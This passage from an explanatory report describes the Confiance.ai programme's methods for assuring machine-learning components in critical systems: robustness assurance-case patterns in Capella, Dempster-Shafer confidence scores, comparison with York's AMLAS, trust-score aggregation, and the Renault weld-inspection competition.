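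In the verification branch, the team trains the network in the usual way, then checks its robustness by formal proof around selected images or by testing. The team can choose the most accurate network, but the results apply only to the images checked. The team may also discover late in the project that the network isn't robust enough.

Both branches depend on ε covering the disturbances that matter. Paterson and colleagues caution that local robustness is mathematically convenient but "can lose semantic meaning, which is crucial for safety". Moderate fog might brighten most pixels by 0.2, yet a driver would still see the same street and the same pedestrian. A proof for L∞ changes up to 0.03 does not cover that fog, though it does cover many noise patterns that no camera will produce. A complete argument therefore also needs the claim that the chosen norm and limit represent the conditions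 in the ODD, which is hard to support for weather.

### Turning the chosen branch into a plan in Capella

IRT SystemX commissioned the software company Obeo to add assurance cases to Capella, the open-source modelling tool in which the programme recorded its processes. In Obeo's description, engineers attach properties to "exchange items", Capella's term for the things that pass between activities. They define their vocabulary in shared glossaries, so that "robust" has one meaning throughout the model, and draw the argument in a GSN editor. They can also combine properties into contract-like conditions on an activity. For example, a training activity might accept only data whose labels someone has checked.

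The model contains both the workflow and the argument, so the software can use one to extend the other. Each solution in the chosen branch needs an activity that produces it. Mussot and colleagues present tools that automatically collect these activities into a verification and validation plan. In 2022, Adeljouma and colleagues listed automating such work as a future step.

If the detector's engineers choose the L2 norm and Lipschitz training, their plan might include these tasks:

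- Confirm that the finished network respects the chosen value of L.
- Calculate the safe distance for every test image and report how many fall short of ε.
- Check that the test images cover the ODD.
- Repeat the calculation after converting the network for the car's chip, since quantisation changes the weights.

If a team chose formal verification, its plan would instead include running a proof tool and selecting a sample of images. Obeo's extension can also export the properties and the argument as a Word document, so an assessor can read them without learning Capella.

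Obeo reports that IRT SystemX deployed the extension to all its internal users. This is good evidence that the software worked well enough for the programme's own staff, but much weaker evidence about certification, where an outside assessor with reasons to be sceptical reads the argument.

### Scoring the uncertainty in an argument

At the start of a project, an engineer has to choose between several branches of the robustness pattern without any results to guide the choice. Techniques for robust machine learning differ widely in maturity, so in *Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning*, Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues (2024) ask experts how much they trust each part of the pattern and calculate a score for each branch.

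The calculation uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. For a given claim, an expert divides a total of 1 into three parts. Belief (Bel) is the support for the claim being true, disbelief (Disb) is the support for it being false, and uncertainty is the remainder.

An ordinary probability merges the last two. Someone who has tossed a coin thousands of times and found it fair would give "the next toss will be heads" a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about the coin would give 0 to both and leave an uncertainty of 1. Each might state a probability of one half, but the first person knows far more. Two further quantities keep the cases apart:

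Conf = Bel + Disb

Dec = (1 + Bel − Disb)/2

Conf, the confidence, measures how much of the total comes from evidence for or against the claim. It is 1 for the tested coin and 0 for the unknown one. Dec, the decision, runs from 0 for complete rejection to 1 for complete acceptance, and is 0.5 for both coins. It splits the uncertainty equally between true and false.

Experts judge two things at each step of the argument. One is trust in the premise, for example that training kept L at or below 1. The other is the appropriateness of the inference, which is whether a network with that property would be robust in the required sense. The inference can be wrong even if L was measured accurately.

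In the simplest case, with one premise and independent judgements, belief in the conclusion is belief in the premise multiplied by belief in the inference. With invented values of 0.95 for the premise and 0.90 for the inference, the result is 0.855. The expert has to judge disbelief separately, because a network can be robust without Lipschitz training. If the premise is false, the expert may be uncertain about the conclusion instead of rejecting it.

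The published robustness example compares Lipschitz training with two other techniques. In certified robust training, the network learns from a calculated worst case around each training image, so that a proof is more likely to succeed afterwards. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A clear enough majority implies that no small change to the image can overturn the result, with a known statistical margin of error. The experts' beliefs and disbeliefs lead to these scores:

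| Technique | Belief | Disbelief | Conf | Dec | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz training | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.955 | 0.07 |
| Certified robust training | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

Randomised smoothing ranks last almost entirely because of uncertainty. Its disbelief is only 0.01 higher than that of the other two techniques, while its uncertainty is two to three times as large. A team that wanted to use it would have reason to investigate further before ruling it out. Just 0.03 more belief in certified robust training would produce a tie for first place.

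These numbers rank arguments and don't measure any model's robustness. A belief of 0.92 doesn't mean that a detector withstands 92% of disturbances. Experts can score the pattern before anyone has trained a network, so a well-trained detector and a badly trained one would start with the same score.

### Can such scores be trusted?

In the NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) are doubtful about this family of methods. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give working safety engineers trustworthy results. Proponents seldom ran controlled experiments or checked their methods against past projects, and usually offered one example with a plausible answer. Idmessaoud and colleagues likewise demonstrate their method on a single use case. A better test would be to have several groups of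 experts score the same pattern independently and check whether their rankings agree.

Rushby objects to calculating confidence this way because credible probabilities are very hard to assess for many kinds of evidence, and because the calculation tends to ignore the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Scoring the inference separately from the premise partly answers the second objection, though the expert still reduces the reasoning to a number.

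Rushby would prefer to confine uncertainty to the evidence. Reviewers would weigh each body of evidence against a threshold, and every step of the argument above the evidence would have to follow by strict logic. The argument "The model is locally robust on the test images, so it is robust in use" fails that standard. To repair it, the team has to add premises, including one that the test images represent the ODD and another that ε covers the disturbances found there. The weakest parts of the argument then become explicit claims that somebody has to defend, whereas a score, such as an appropriateness of 0.9, could hide them. Rushby admits that his proposal is radical and may not be feasible.

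He also worries about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook problems. The certification authority may be the only independent reviewer of a custom-made case, so he recommends starting from templates that a whole community has scrutinised. Confiance.ai's library partly meets this recommendation because several companies and institutes could share it, but an aviation standard gets much wider review.

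In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe that notations such as GSN still typically lack an agreed way to derive confidence. They use subjective logic, which also works with belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

### Comparison with York's AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed the best-known alternative, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson and colleagues describe six stages: setting the scope, then assuring the requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Each stage has its own GSN pattern, and the completed patterns together form a safety case for the whole ML component. Confiance.ai's procedure starts from one property of one item and focuses more on the choice between techniques.

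AMLAS also defines robustness by road conditions instead of a mathematical norm. In its worked example, a detector must find stop signs with a mean average precision (a combined score for finding, classifying and locating objects) of at least 0.90. It must do so across 1,728 combinations of four levels each of rain and fog, four glare conditions, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The engineers then increase simulated fog until the score drops below 0.90, and compare that point with the fog they expect in service. A safety engineer can interpret this result more easily than an L2 distance, but it depends on how realistic the simulated fog is.

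AMLAS accepts formal verification as evidence if the team justifies that the property it proved represents the intent of the safety requirement. A Confiance.ai robustness argument could supply the proof. To justify using it, the team would have to address the difference between a small change in pixels and a real condition such as a foggy street.

AMLAS has a stronger public record. Other groups have applied it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. Hawkins and colleagues published a complete safety argument for a wildfire alert system. Paterson and colleagues still list basic open questions, including how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data from a safety perspective.

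Confiance.ai's library was far from covering a whole component. In March 2024, six months before the programme ended, the team reported that it covered only a small set of properties. The library also didn't yet include dependencies between strategies, which matter because choices in one part of an argument can rule out choices elsewhere. For instance, the standard guarantee for randomised smoothing uses the L2 norm, so a team that has set its limit in L∞ can't use it directly. Impact analysis was missing too, so engineers who retrained the detector with more pictures of wheelchair users would have had to work out by hand which claims had lost their evidence and which tests to repeat.

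## What difficulties did Confiance.ai report, and who uses its method now?

Confiance.ai's members reported several problems, including the incomplete library of arguments. Some of the others had more to do with how companies organise their engineers than with algorithms.

### Getting two professions to share one process

Systems engineers expect to write down what a component must do before anyone builds it, whereas ML engineers usually try a model, look at the results and try again. Thales says that having to describe all foreseeable operating conditions before collecting data "shakes up the habits of AI researchers or engineers". A Renault interviewee in IRT SystemX's *Designing trustworthy AI-based systems* (2025) said that before using ML at all, an engineering company has to organise itself around its data, including who owns and manages them.

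The programme responded by drawing the ML work as diagrams in Capella and attaching a role to each activity. An engineer can open "evaluate the trained ML model", then robustness, then the individual tasks and the tools for them. Awadid and colleagues report that Capella could not express everything the team needed, so the programme had a plug-in developed. In early 2024 the diagrams still did not cover every step of the engineering cycle.

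The two groups also needed a common vocabulary, because a word like "accuracy" can describe a data set, a model or a complete system. Mattioli, Tachet and colleagues, in *ML System Engineering Supported by a Body of Knowledge*, describe how the programme collected definitions from standards bodies, research projects and scientific papers, and wrote new ones where those did not fit. Data scientists, software engineers and safety engineers then reviewed the result.

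### Fitting a model onto small hardware

A processor for a car or an aircraft has to meet limits on size, weight, power, response time, reliability and cost, and may also need certification. According to IRT Saint Exupéry, engineers look for a suitable combination of hardware and software by drawing on past projects, analysis and "above all, experimental exploration".

Engineers can calculate how much memory a network's weights need. A network with 100 million weights needs 400 megabytes at four bytes per weight, or 100 megabytes at one. But engineers have to run the smaller version on a chip to find out how much accuracy it loses and whether it is fast enough. Five candidate chips, four levels of precision and six pruned versions of the model make 120 combinations, and measurements of one may be little help in predicting how another will perform. The W-shaped process doesn't specify which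 combination to try first.

### Why is it hard to give a model one trust score?

Managers and assessors would like a single number to indicate how far they can trust a model. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) set out a way to calculate one, but they concede that trustworthiness is not strictly measurable because it is not a physical quantity that can be compared with a reference.

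Their method has four steps. The team arranges the relevant attributes in a tree, finds a measure for each, converts every measure to a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the results. The third step already involves a lot of judgement. For example, the paper scores how up to date a piece of data is with

timeliness = (1 − age / shelf life)ˢ

where experts choose both the shelf life and the exponent s. One-year-old data with a shelf life of four years score 0.75 if s is 1 and 0.56 if s is 2. Explainability is harder still, since there is no agreed scale for it and people have to judge whether an explanation is any good.

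The fourth step was the one the programme left open. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which assumes that the attributes are independent. Mattioli and colleagues call this a major limitation and suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every group of attributes as well as to each one alone. With two attributes scoring a and b, where a is the lower score, it is

C = a + w · (b − a)

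where w is the weight of the better-scoring attribute on its own. Suppose a team thinks that robustness and monitoring (noticing images the model can't handle) are worth little without each other, and sets w at 0.2 for both. A model with 0.5 on each gets 0.5. A model with 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other gets 0.26, although its plain average is also 0.5. The drawback is the number of weights. Six attributes have 62 groups that need one, not counting the empty group and the full set, and somebody has to justify them all.

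In 2023 this step was described as work in progress. Two months after the programme ended, Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) proposed using tropical algebra instead, in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking a maximum or minimum, and multiplication with ordinary addition. Taking a minimum is appealing in safety work because high scores can't make up for the weakest one.

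When the programme's successor organisation needed a score in 2025, for a public competition on inspecting Renault's welds, it went back to a weighted mean. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* gives these weights:

| Attribute | What the test looks at | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Errors, their cost and the time per image | 0.30 |
| Robustness | Results under blur, changed light, rotation and shifts | 0.25 |
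| Monitoring | Recognising images outside the ODD | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty | Whether stated probabilities match actual error rates | 0.15 |
| Generalisation | Results on types of weld absent from training | 0.05 |
| Drift | Results as image quality gradually worsens | 0.05 |

A model with zero for monitoring and full marks for everything else would still score 80 out of 100. The formula leaves out explainability, although the competition's announcement, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, had listed it as a criterion. The organisers also adjusted the weights and scales after trying them on imaginary models, so that a good model would score around 90 and one that always answered "unknown" around 10. This is a sensible way to rank entries in one competition, but it gives no reason to think that an 85 for weld inspection means the same as an 85 for pedestrian detection.

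The general problem remains open. *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) still offered a new method as an alternative to fragmented evaluation tools. Thales wrote in 2026 that even selecting the relevant attributes is not straightforward, because the choice depends on the application.

### What the industrial trials found

In February 2024, Awadid and colleagues reported that the programme had tried each method separately on a use case, but had not yet tried a sequence of methods, with different tools, on the same case. This matters because problems often appear when one activity hands its results to the next. For instance, a robustness test may be written for an ODD format that the data team never produced.

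A few weeks later, IRT SystemX announced that Renault's weld inspection had been the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. The two accounts may describe different moments, as conference papers are usually written months before they appear. Renault already knew that AI could inspect the welds on vehicle frames, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially for critical welds, so the partners applied the programme's tools for robustness, explainability and monitoring. The announcement gives no error rates, and does not say which steps the evaluation covered or whether the managers changed their minds.

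Thales worked on detecting objects in aerial images. It checked the algorithm, added synthetic images to the training data and used the programme's attributes and scores to evaluate the model. IRT SystemX calls these initial steps towards industrial use. The announcement gives more detail about Air Liquide, which uses cameras to count gas bottles. The company used generative AI to remove raindrops and snowflakes from its images and make night scenes look like daytime, without retraining the counting model. It reported precision above 98% and fewer errors at night, but the announcement gives no earlier figure for comparison. A miscount also affects stock-keeping, so it is much less serious than failing to detect a pedestrian.

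Awadid and Robert tested the robustness procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in industry. They could not publish the detailed results because the use cases were confidential. They do report that feedback from the companies led the programme to improve AIMOS, one of its testing tools, which suggests the companies used the tool. Outsiders, including companies deciding whether to adopt the procedure, still can't tell how often it found a fault that ordinary testing would have missed.

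Assuring generative AI was outside the programme's remit, though Air Liquide used it as a tool. The programme's white paper suggests that some results also apply to generative AI, citing experience with image generation and one language-processing case.

### Renault's welds as a public test

The 2025 competition made part of the Renault case public. The model labels a photograph of a weld "OK", "KO" (defective) or "unknown", and an operator checks every weld not marked OK. According to the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, the model must never classify a defective weld as OK. The scoring penalty is therefore 3,000 for a missed defect and 30 for a false alarm.

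The competition data contain 22,851 images, of which only 500 show defects, so a model that always answered OK would be right about 98% of the time. The organisers' standard test set is a representative fifth of the data and should hold about 100 defective welds. If a model caught all 100, the usual statistical bound would support only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 3% of defects. To show a miss rate below one in a thousand, a model would have to catch about 3,000 defective welds without missing any. Renault's larger public data set has roughly 1,600 defective welds in about 114,000 images.

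The ODD also differs between documents. The Foundation's description allows welds to be rotated by up to 10 degrees and shifted by 5 millimetres, or about 100 pixels. The evaluation protocol rotates images by up to 30 degrees but shifts them by no more than 20 pixels in each direction. A model could therefore get full marks for shifts without being tested on most of the permitted range. For blur and brightness, the organisers set the limit at the point where they could no longer see the weld. The limits in the programme's own showcase are strikingly loose, given that it had argued engineers should state such limits before testing.

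More than a thousand competition submissions raised the overall score from 30 to 85, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). On the organisers' scale, a hypothetical model that misclassifies 2.5% to 5% of images scores about 90, so 85 is respectable but far from error-free. Entrants could see their scores and revise their models during the development phase, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the test. According to the competition announcement, a human operator still performed this inspection throughout, for legal reasons related to user safety.

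### Who maintains the method, and who uses it?

The programme opened its Body of Knowledge to industry and researchers in March 2024. Visitors to the website can select an engineering activity to see a diagram and written guidance. The site also includes the programme's vocabulary and descriptions of who does what.

The European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit organisation founded in Brussels in September 2025, now maintains the method. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales led the year of preparation before its founding. The association has more than 30 member organisations, over 130 guidelines and 50 tools, and had issued about 30 open-source releases by November 2025. It says that the programme validated these resources on about a dozen industrial cases, including automated driving and aircraft landing, but its summary gives no results. Membership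 is also weak evidence that an organisation uses the method, since research laboratories and training providers can join without building a critical system.

Other companies sell help with the work. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, lists compliance tools from Airbus Protect and engineering services from Sopra Steria, as well as a specialised master's degree at CentraleSupélec. It also reports plans for a start-up and for research on generative AI, systems that combine ML with physical models, and cybersecurity.

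Thales is the clearest case of a company building on the programme's work. Its January 2026 paper reuses the W diagram and extends it to complex systems that reason with explicit rules. Thales also identifies a serious practical limit, as it considers going through the whole W infeasible each time a model needs an urgent update. For example, an enemy can camouflage tanks with vegetation overnight, and a detection model may then need an update within hours or days. Thales wants industry and the approving authorities to develop a faster procedure together.

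The programme's ideas have also reached the railways. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom use the weld ODD as an example and refer to the programme's system definitions. They say railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. For the strictest railway functions, dangerous failures must occur less than once in 100 million hours, while developers typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy in their models. A model that makes one decision a second with 99% accuracy averages 36 mistakes an hour. Most may be harmless, but the rest of the system would have to catch nearly all of the dangerous ones.

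The association's summary, IRT SystemX's announcement and Thales' paper mention no product that was certified, or accepted by a regulator, on the basis of the Confiance.ai method. In Thales' article about its paper, *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems*, a Thales researcher notes that flight controls in commercial aircraft contain no AI and that EASA does not currently envisage allowing it for the most critical functions. The association still describes certification as something for members to practise in pilot projects "ahead of standards". Mattioli and colleagues wrote in 2024 that following the Body of Knowledge does not guarantee that a system complies with regulations, though it may help a company justify that it does.
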